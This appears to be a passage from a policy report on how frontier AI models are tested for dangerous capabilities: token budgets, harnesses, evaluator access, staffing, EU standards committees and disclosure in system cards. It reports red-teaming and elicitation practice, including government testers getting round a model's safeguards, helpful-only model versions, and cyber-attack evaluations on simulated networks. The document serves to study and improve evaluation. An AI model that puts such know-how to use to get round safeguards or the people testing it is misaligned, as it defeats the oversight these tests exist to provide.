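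The teams disagree only because the threshold lies between 40 minutes and 4 hours. With a threshold of 20 minutes or 8 hours, they would reach the same verdict. For the strongest models, the range is wider in absolute terms, from roughly 2 hours at the small budget to 14 hours at the large one.

A standards committee could end this disagreement by fixing the budget, without needing AISI's unwritten know-how. Choosing the number is harder, because it depends on how much an attacker could spend, and the price of tokens keeps falling. AISI is working on an alternative it calls a "minimum informative budget", which evaluators would find by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows. A committee could make that check a rule without specifying the number.

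The token budget also affects forecasts. For models released over the past year, the growth trend in AISI's cyber horizons is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### ARC-AGI-3 and a developer's knowledge of its own models

Even with equal budgets, two teams can get different results because only one of their harnesses suits the model. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules as it plays. It tests reasoning rather than any dangerous capability, but its organiser, ARC Prize, and OpenAI got very different scores from the same model and worked out why.

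OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept and long histories summarised. When its researchers switched on the two settings that do this, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

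ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when ranking models, but a poor one when finding out how much harm a model could do, because an attacker would use whichever settings worked best.

ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score is 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one adapted to its provider. In the standard harness, the score also depended heavily on the reasoning effort the testers selected and fell as low as 17.5%. In the adapted harness, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, and every run cost less than the cheapest run in the standard harness.

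ARC Prize's *Results* records that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November 2026 with an adapted setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

This is fairly strong evidence that a developer can know something important about testing its own model that an experienced outside tester has missed. It is weaker evidence that such knowledge stays with the developer, because the knowledge here concerned only two settings in a product OpenAI already sold, and ARC Prize was using them within about two months of OpenAI's post.

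Outsiders have also achieved large gains without the developer's help. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, scored 99.95% with Anthropic's Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16%, according to its makers' post *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. The post advertises the toolkit, so the makers had a strong incentive to tune heavily for this test.

### When simple agents match the specialists

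*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that METR's simple harnesses fall well behind the ones companies put a lot of work into, at least on METR's autonomous tasks, most of which involve software. METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

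METR gave Claude Code four times as many tokens to check whether it had run short, and the preliminary result barely changed. But Claude Code and Codex are mostly meant to be used with a person checking in, which METR's tasks don't allow. METR also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5 did.

METR's staff are also experienced. Preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's two harnesses and GPT-5 in the other, and the comparison used those pairings. Staff also read the records of suspicious failures and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of a stray space or line break. A less careful team could have used the same simple harnesses and reported a difference that didn't exist.

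*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that switching harnesses changed a model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. An evaluator who sets a tight token budget may therefore see a large difference between two harnesses that would score nearly the same with a generous budget. However, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative signs that harnesses designed for a particular benchmark can beat a general one.

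Palisade tested outside skill more directly by inviting anyone to enter AI agents in two hacking contests in March 2025 (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*). The first contest had 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent, the design behind the 95% score on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half of them. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven entries solved 19.

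The four had very different origins. One was a start-up's harness that had taken about 500 hours to develop, and another was an individual's design that had taken 17. A third came from a frontier AI developer. The last was Claude Code as sold, which Palisade had only prompted to solve such challenges. In this contest, the frontier developer's entry did no better than the individual's. But 19 out of 20 is close to the maximum, so the test was too easy to show whether the start-up's extra hours of development had produced a better harness.

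A harder contest a week later suggested that they might have been. The start-up's agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with outside machines, and Palisade had not built its harness for that. Only two teams took part, and the contest ranked whole agents, so differences between the underlying models may have contributed to the gap.

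The contests are evidence against the idea that only developers and governments have the skill. Palisade were the specialists in elicitation, and a company outside that circle beat them by four to one. But getting outsiders to take part may be harder than finding capable ones. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI hacking, and none accepted; the winning company had volunteered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that, after release, third parties have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal more cyber ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

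### Do better models need less skilled elicitation?

On a fixed set of tasks, they probably do. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. Some of the evaluator's tricks also lose value as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues tested splitting a budget across ten separate attempts on five benchmarks, and newer models gained less from it on all five. On FrontierMath, the three newest models all did worse that way than with one long attempt.

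Evaluators then move on to harder tasks, where the budget and the harness matter again. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The ARC-AGI-3 results show no clear narrowing of the gap between harnesses. The better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points on the public games, and on later tests it raised GPT-6 Astra's by 37 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by about 30.

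How much a safety-threshold result depends on the evaluator varies with how close the model is to the threshold. If the model is well past it, an ordinary team with a simple harness will probably find that out, and one sound demonstration is enough to show it, even if other attempts were clumsy. If the model seems to fall just short, the verdict depends on whether the evaluators tried hard enough. A developer that reports a score just under a threshold therefore needs much better evidence that its elicitation was thorough than one that reports a score above it.

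## Staff, model access and committee seats

Testing a model thoroughly takes experienced staff, computing power and access to the model, preferably before its release. Few organisations other than the developers have all three, and most of those that do have access only because the model's developer agreed to share it.

### Who runs the tests

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has substantial computing resources and what it calls priority access to top models. In October 2025 Narayan, a British technology minister, told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since its founding (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Narayan gave the same figure six months later, so the real number is probably higher by now. Westminster Brief records another parliamentary exchange in which a minister called AISI "one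 of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment. Ministers tend to praise their own institutes, but if this is even roughly right, very few people outside the developers have tested the leading models of several companies before release.

The details of this access are hard to check, though. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models AISI is testing.

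Some people work at both AISI and a developer over the course of their careers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has recruited top technical talent despite paying less than private companies. Each person who moves brings unwritten know-how, the kind of transfer Collins found among laser builders. AISI could lose this expertise quickly if developers hired its staff back.

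In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still had that name in July 2026, when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, so American officials who test models already work in the same agency as standards specialists, whereas AISI has no such tie to JTC 21.

The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has a power that AISI lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has received are insufficient, or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can request access to the model, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It is less clear how much testing its own staff could do. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about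 EU institutions, the Commission wrote that two units of the AI Office have technical expertise in AI. Its example was a review of JTC 21's draft standards a year earlier, which took about a dozen officials. Reading a draft standard is different from working out why a model got stuck halfway through a simulated attack. If the Commission has to appoint outsiders for that work, it will be competing with everyone else for the same few experts.

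That pool includes third-party evaluators such as METR, Irregular and Apollo Research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe Apollo as one of the organisations that grew up around AISI, and they cite a figure of 12,500 jobs in British AI assurance. Assurance covers much more than dangerous capability testing, so the figure is little help in estimating how many people could run a test like AISI's. Comparable head counts for the developers' own testing teams are scarce, so it is difficult to say what share of the skilled people work there.

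### Access by permission

AISI has no legal right to see a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, calls the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it "is not a regulator". Its work depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access before release or oblige a company to act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's own. The MPs list the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety law. They also note that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, so a new law might be hard to enforce.

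The arrangement had come under strain two months before. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but evaluators often get less time than that for an entire test. A 17-day delay could easily use up the whole period between a model being ready and its release, so that even AISI's skilled staff could not test it beforehand.

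A government institute with access to a model may still have little say over its release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a peer telling the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that the company had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both beforehand. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch, which is separate from the skill to test models.

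The kind of access matters as well as the date. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each covering what an evaluator can do with the model and what the developer reveals about it. The paper matches these levels to the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access and says this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

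| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
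| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, and they note that the standards behind it may change. If they are right, a developer could give evaluators only AL1, the lowest of the three access levels, and call it best practice. Evaluators with that access would have missed the code-writing ability that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover only by fine-tuning, however good their prompts were.

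The quality of black-box access varies widely, however. A developer can provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters that screen its output. The evaluator then has a much better chance of finding the limits of what the model can do. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps, because it can show whether the model refused a task or tried and failed.

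In practice, evaluators have mostly had low levels of access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, limited information that frequently can't be verified, and days rather than weeks to do their work. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some more recent evaluations have lasted longer or included access to the model's reasoning, so conditions have improved somewhat, but unevenly.

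Short access periods favour organisations that have evaluated models before. Palisade spent five weeks improving the harness its agent used to solve nearly all of InterCode-CTF. An evaluator with four days needs to arrive with tasks and a harness that already work, and has little time to discover that the harness is cutting off half of the model's output. A newcomer of equal talent would probably get a worse result, the developer would have less reason to invite them again, and the established evaluators would gain more experience. The way developers ration access could therefore explain part of the concentration of skill.

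Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. Even partial access to the internals can reveal trade secrets such as the model's size. Charnock and colleagues also mention that evaluators who work for several companies might carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Developers would see this as a leak, but it is also how evaluators develop a shared craft, and a standards committee would benefit from members who had learned it. Charnock and colleagues argue that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms could control most of these risks, as they do in other industries. However, developers need staff to run these measures, and the people with the right experience may be busy.

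### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company who will explain what they are looking at. A dispute at OpenAI concerned this kind of contact. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

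The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts are compatible. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff may send to outsiders, and following them strictly may leave an evaluator with too little information. Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether the three went beyond what their work required. But the effect on other employees may be the same whoever was right. Staff who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less, and the access levels in the table wouldn't show the change. If a developer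 made its staff nervous about informal conversations, evaluators would lose the kind of help that Collins's laser builders relied on.

### How people get onto JTC 21

The standards committee JTC 21 recruits differently. According to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, a company or other organisation usually pays a membership fee to a national standards body and asks to join its delegation. The delegations hold the votes in JTC 21 and are supposed to present positions that their national bodies have already agreed by consensus. In the working groups that draft the standards, experts speak for themselves and their employers.

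JTC 21 doesn't pay these experts to take part, and they typically cover their own travel and hotel costs. This is a small expense for a large company, but a non-profit evaluator has to give up, perhaps for years, the time of someone who could be testing a model. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

A company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One long-standing expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus, but they turned out to have the same line manager. An American evaluator with no European office would find it harder to join even one. AISI and Apollo Research are better placed, because the British standards body still takes part in European standardisation after Brexit.

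Adding even a few evaluators to a committee could still make a large difference. An officer from one national AI committee said that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a draft often starts as an empty page with an open call for contributions, so whoever already has a written policy can shape how the standard is framed. Developers have such policies on dangerous capability tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves "many" and "hardened" undefined, would be a natural first draft unless someone else brought a better one.

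The measures that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work narrowed the group further. A small group of experts who were already active in JTC 21 drafts the six most delayed texts. It sends the drafts to the working groups for final comments and then to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. If the enquiry goes well, the standards bodies skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC presents this as exceptional and temporary. But if JTC 21 used this procedure for a standard on frontier models, an outside evaluator who first saw the draft at the enquiry could point out that a method didn't work, and the committee could publish the method anyway and correct it later.

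### Who the members are

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people involved in JTC 21 and found 143. The Commission had told it there were more than 200 experts. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. The investigation does not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

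In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. In January 2025, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

The classification of consultants could explain much of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the 24 people from consultancies as industry, which leaves a non-industry share of 45% in its sample. If all 24 had ticked "independent", that share would be 62%. Outsiders can't settle this, because consultants don't have to declare whose interests they are paid to represent. Both counts also rely on what people chose to report about themselves.

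Neither count shows how many members have run a dangerous capability evaluation on a frontier model, which is more relevant, and no public record does either. JTC 21's internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, not their professional affiliation or experience. The Commission holds no official statistics on members' backgrounds, and it describes the questionnaire as covering matters such as nationality, gender and the interests people represent. Corporate Europe Observatory recorded members' employers, but an employer is weak evidence of evaluation experience. A Google employee on the committee might have tested Gemini or spent a career on standards. The Microsoft employee who led Ireland's delegation was a national standards officer.

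The number may not be zero, and it would be unfair to hold a low number against the committee, since the Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, where other expertise matters more. In its January 2025 answer to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) stressed that its request referred to the need for expertise in fundamental rights, and named several organisations that had joined to provide it. This is mildly encouraging for frontier testing. When the Commission asked for a kind of expertise that product-safety committees had rarely needed, some people who had it joined, although they were few and had less money than the companies. A request on general-purpose models could ask for evaluators in the same way, but they would have to come from developers, institutes and third-party evaluators that are already short of them.

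Using developers' staff would create an obvious conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no such conflict. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". That objection is stronger for dangerous capability tests than for most subjects, because developers have run so many of them. But if developers' staff take part, a company might help write the test its own next model has to pass.

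### What outsiders can see of the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission answered that it didn't hold the affiliations. It also said that drafts and minutes aren't part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

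Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote back in April 2026 that important issues remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but has not ruled on the documents behind them. She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She thought that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions.

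The Court's ruling limits what a standard on dangerous capability tests could contain. If a finished harmonised standard has to be publicly available, attackers can read it, and so can developers who want to know the test questions in advance.

The drafts are also secret, so evaluators outside the committee can't easily find out whether anyone on it understands their work, and they can't correct a misunderstanding until the enquiry. The Commission can step in earlier, to some extent, because seven of its officials observe JTC 21. They don't vote or draft, but they can warn the experts if a draft is departing from the law. But five of the seven come from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. Their job is to explain the Act, and they may not be the right people to notice that a token budget is far too small.

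The Commission will judge JTC 21's standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, the text of a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company.

A fixed token budget would easily satisfy these criteria. An instruction to keep improving the harness until an experienced evaluator thinks further work is pointless would probably fail the first. The last criterion could rule out checking evaluators instead of prescribing their methods, because a rule that a developer's testing team must be competent is a rule about the company. But the checklist was made for product standards, and the Commission might apply it differently to models. It already expects one standard, on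 quality management, to deal largely with how a company organises itself. The criterion's wording might also not cover a requirement on outside evaluators. A committee that wanted to regulate evaluators' skill would have to settle this with the Commission before it started writing.

### Where newcomers can learn

The field is more open than much of this suggests, because people outside the well-known organisations can now learn a good deal of the work. Ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped. Several of these bodies use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, as do independent evaluators, so someone who has learned to build a test in one institute can read and run a test from another. However, the number of institutes doesn't show how many skilled people each has, and a new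 institute with a handful of staff may mostly be running tests that AISI designed.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more to increase the number of people who can evaluate AI. An outsider can test such a model for as long as they like, inspect its internals, fine-tune it and publish the results without permission. This is AL3 model access, which is more than evaluators normally get to a closed model, although the outsider may still lack information about how the developer trained the open one. Charnock and colleagues looked to research on open-weight models, among other places, for examples of innovative testing.

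How useful the practice is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

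CAISI's assessment is consistent with this. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which would put the lag at about half a year across a broader range of abilities.

The cost is low. AISI estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. AISI normally makes ten attempts, which would cost an outsider about $460 with GLM-5.2 or $12 with V4-Pro. The outsider would also need a simulated network to attack. AISI had experts build its networks, and for most newcomers, building one is likely to be a bigger obstacle than paying for tokens.

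Outsiders are already using these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, separately evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. AISI, which tested narrow skills and long attacks, found a lag of several months. The tests measured different abilities, so the difference doesn't show that either company made a mistake. But it does mean that having more people run evaluations won't automatically produce an agreed answer.

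In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, if open models lag by 4 to 7 months, closed models could handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models could. An evaluator who had practised on the open models would need to adapt, but probably not to start again.

Progress at the frontier has not been that smooth, though. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI doesn't know whether open models will repeat them. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps. Someone practising on GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 could learn a lot about harnesses, token budgets and reading failed runs. But they would rarely see a model work through the second half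 of the attack, so they would get little practice judging what stops a stronger model there.

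## Disclosure studies: what is published and what is withheld

An outsider could learn about dangerous capability testing from two kinds of document that developers publish. Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, set out how a company will test its models and act on the results. Model reports, also called system cards, are published alongside a new model and describe the tests the company ran on it. Several groups of researchers have scored these documents against checklists. A low score means that details are missing from the document, but the company may still know them and may have shared them with a government.

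### What the policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with a firm commitment earning more than a phrase like "we may consider". The weighted totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

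Elicitation was one of the leading companies' better scores. The criterion was whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as thorough enough to match what a real attacker could do. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies 0%. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve policies without scoring them, and lists elicitation as missing from five, those of Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The two counts agree, so it is fairly easy to tell whether a policy covers elicitation at all, but deciding whether it deserves 75% or 90% takes more judgement.

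The companies promised much less about outside checks. None scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation protocols. Anthropic scored highest for letting third parties repeat its evaluations, at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%, but both kept the decision on whether to allow this. All twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. So even if OpenAI describes its elicitation strategy very well, readers must still trust that its staff carried it out well.

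A policy is also weak evidence of what a company does. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. Other companies may test more thoroughly than their policies require. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything.

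Scores also depend on which documents are counted. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts things like research and model reports, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20%. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026.

### What the model reports leave out

Model reports are closer to the actual testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, proposes a standard for how these reports describe chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, cover details such as the number of questions, the model version tested, how the testers elicited its performance, and how well human experts did. Some criteria are alternatives (a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a model), so at most 23 apply to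 any one test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were marking against their own idea of a good report, but they invited the companies' safety teams to dispute the marks.

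On one test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and on another 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies left out different things, so each could improve its reports by copying the other two. A report combining the best practice from all three would at least partly meet 16 of the 23 criteria and fully meet eight.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, a full description of elicitation, or a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic both did well on elicitation in Stelling and colleagues' study of policies, so a company can explain its general approach well and still not record what its testers did on a particular test, which an outsider would need to know to repeat it.

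Small details of how a test is run can change how the result looks. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But OpenAI did not warn in its report that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

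Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One expert score came from a harder version of the test, which makes the model look better in that comparison. Anyone who knew the literature could have made these comparisons, so the missing baseline did not depend on secret knowledge.

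The study covers only one subject and one type of test. It leaves out red teaming, in which experts probe the model freely, and trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, examined whether outsiders could repeat the tests. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. This is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the group of companies was different. There were some real reversals, though, such as AI21 Labs disclosing its training compute in 2024 but not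 in 2025.

Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts others would need to repeat its risk evaluation. "Risks" here include bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million and openly releases the weights of its flagship model. IBM shows that a company can publish everything needed to repeat a risk test, but it has much less to lose by doing so than a developer whose model can write working attacks on a hardened browser.

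The exact wording of an indicator can also affect which companies get the point. Google is not among the four companies, although Reed and colleagues found chemical and biological results in its Gemini report. This is probably because the index gives the point only for results published at release. Reports also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) amended the GPT-6 Astra system card twice in September 2026, once to add results from updated alignment tests and once to cover a new product.

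*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a way to measure the completeness of reporting across a large community repository of published results, which would make changes over time easier to follow. The measure leaves out results that nobody has added to the repository, and its developers expect these to differ systematically from those included. They also warn that their template could entrench one view of what a complete evaluation is. The same could happen with STREAM if a standards committee adopted it before anyone had checked that outsiders can repeat a test from a report that received full marks.

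### Repeating one biology test from autumn 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers a single model that Anthropic released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The evidence included an automated test of modelling and designing RNA sequences.

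*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an attempt by a group of outsiders to assess that determination from the public evidence. It gives some idea of how far an outsider would get in repeating the RNA test.

| Item | What a stranger would need | What the reviewers report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The exact problems and data | The general subject |
| Harness | The software and its tools | Tool use and access to a GPU (a processor suited to AI work) |
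| Budget | Limits on tokens and time | One million tokens and two hours of tool use |
| Attempts | The number of tries and how the testers combined them | Not discussed |
| Scoring | The scoring rule and any pass mark | Not discussed |
| Human baseline | Who took part, how long they had and how they scored | A limit of two to three hours |

The card has about five pages on this test, so the review covers only part of what Anthropic disclosed. But the reviewers, who were looking for weaknesses in the elicitation, wrote that it was difficult to be certain about them without more information. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computing, or justify the limit it chose.

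They base their suspicion on cost. A million tokens cost $50 at Fable 5.1's price, and by their estimate a suitable human scientist earns $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Wages and tokens alone would give a ratio of 6 to 15, so they may have counted the GPU among the model's resources.

One million tokens is also a hundredth of the number AISI allowed Mythos Preview for each attempt at its simulated network attack. The comparison is of limited use, because allowing more tokens doesn't raise scores on every test.

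An outsider with all six items would still need access to the model. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, and the public version, Fable 5.1, blocks some work in biology. A vetted biologist could perhaps run the test, but someone studying evaluation probably could not.

Most of the case against CB-2 depended on experts who worked with the model and judged its strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance, rather than on automated tests. The reviewers think there may have been fewer than ten of these experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic could publish the experts' instructions and scoring sheets, but another panel might still reach a different view. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the public evidence was enough to persuade critical readers, though not enough for them to repeat the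 work.

The cyber tests in the same card should be easier to repeat because they include ExploitBench, a public benchmark whose tasks outsiders can at least get.

### Selective disclosure and the institutes

Reed and colleagues recommend a version of selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes what is safe and shows the rest to someone who can vouch for it. For example, a developer could publish one test question with the name of the pathogen removed. OpenAI did something similar in a 2024 study of biological threats. Publishing a single question also does little to compromise the test if that question ends up in training data. For elicitation, the developer would publish as much as it safely could and give the full details to an independent third party, who would state publicly whether the testers had followed best practice.

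Under the STREAM scoring rules, a developer that says it left out a detail because it is sensitive can still get credit for that detail if a third party attests to it.

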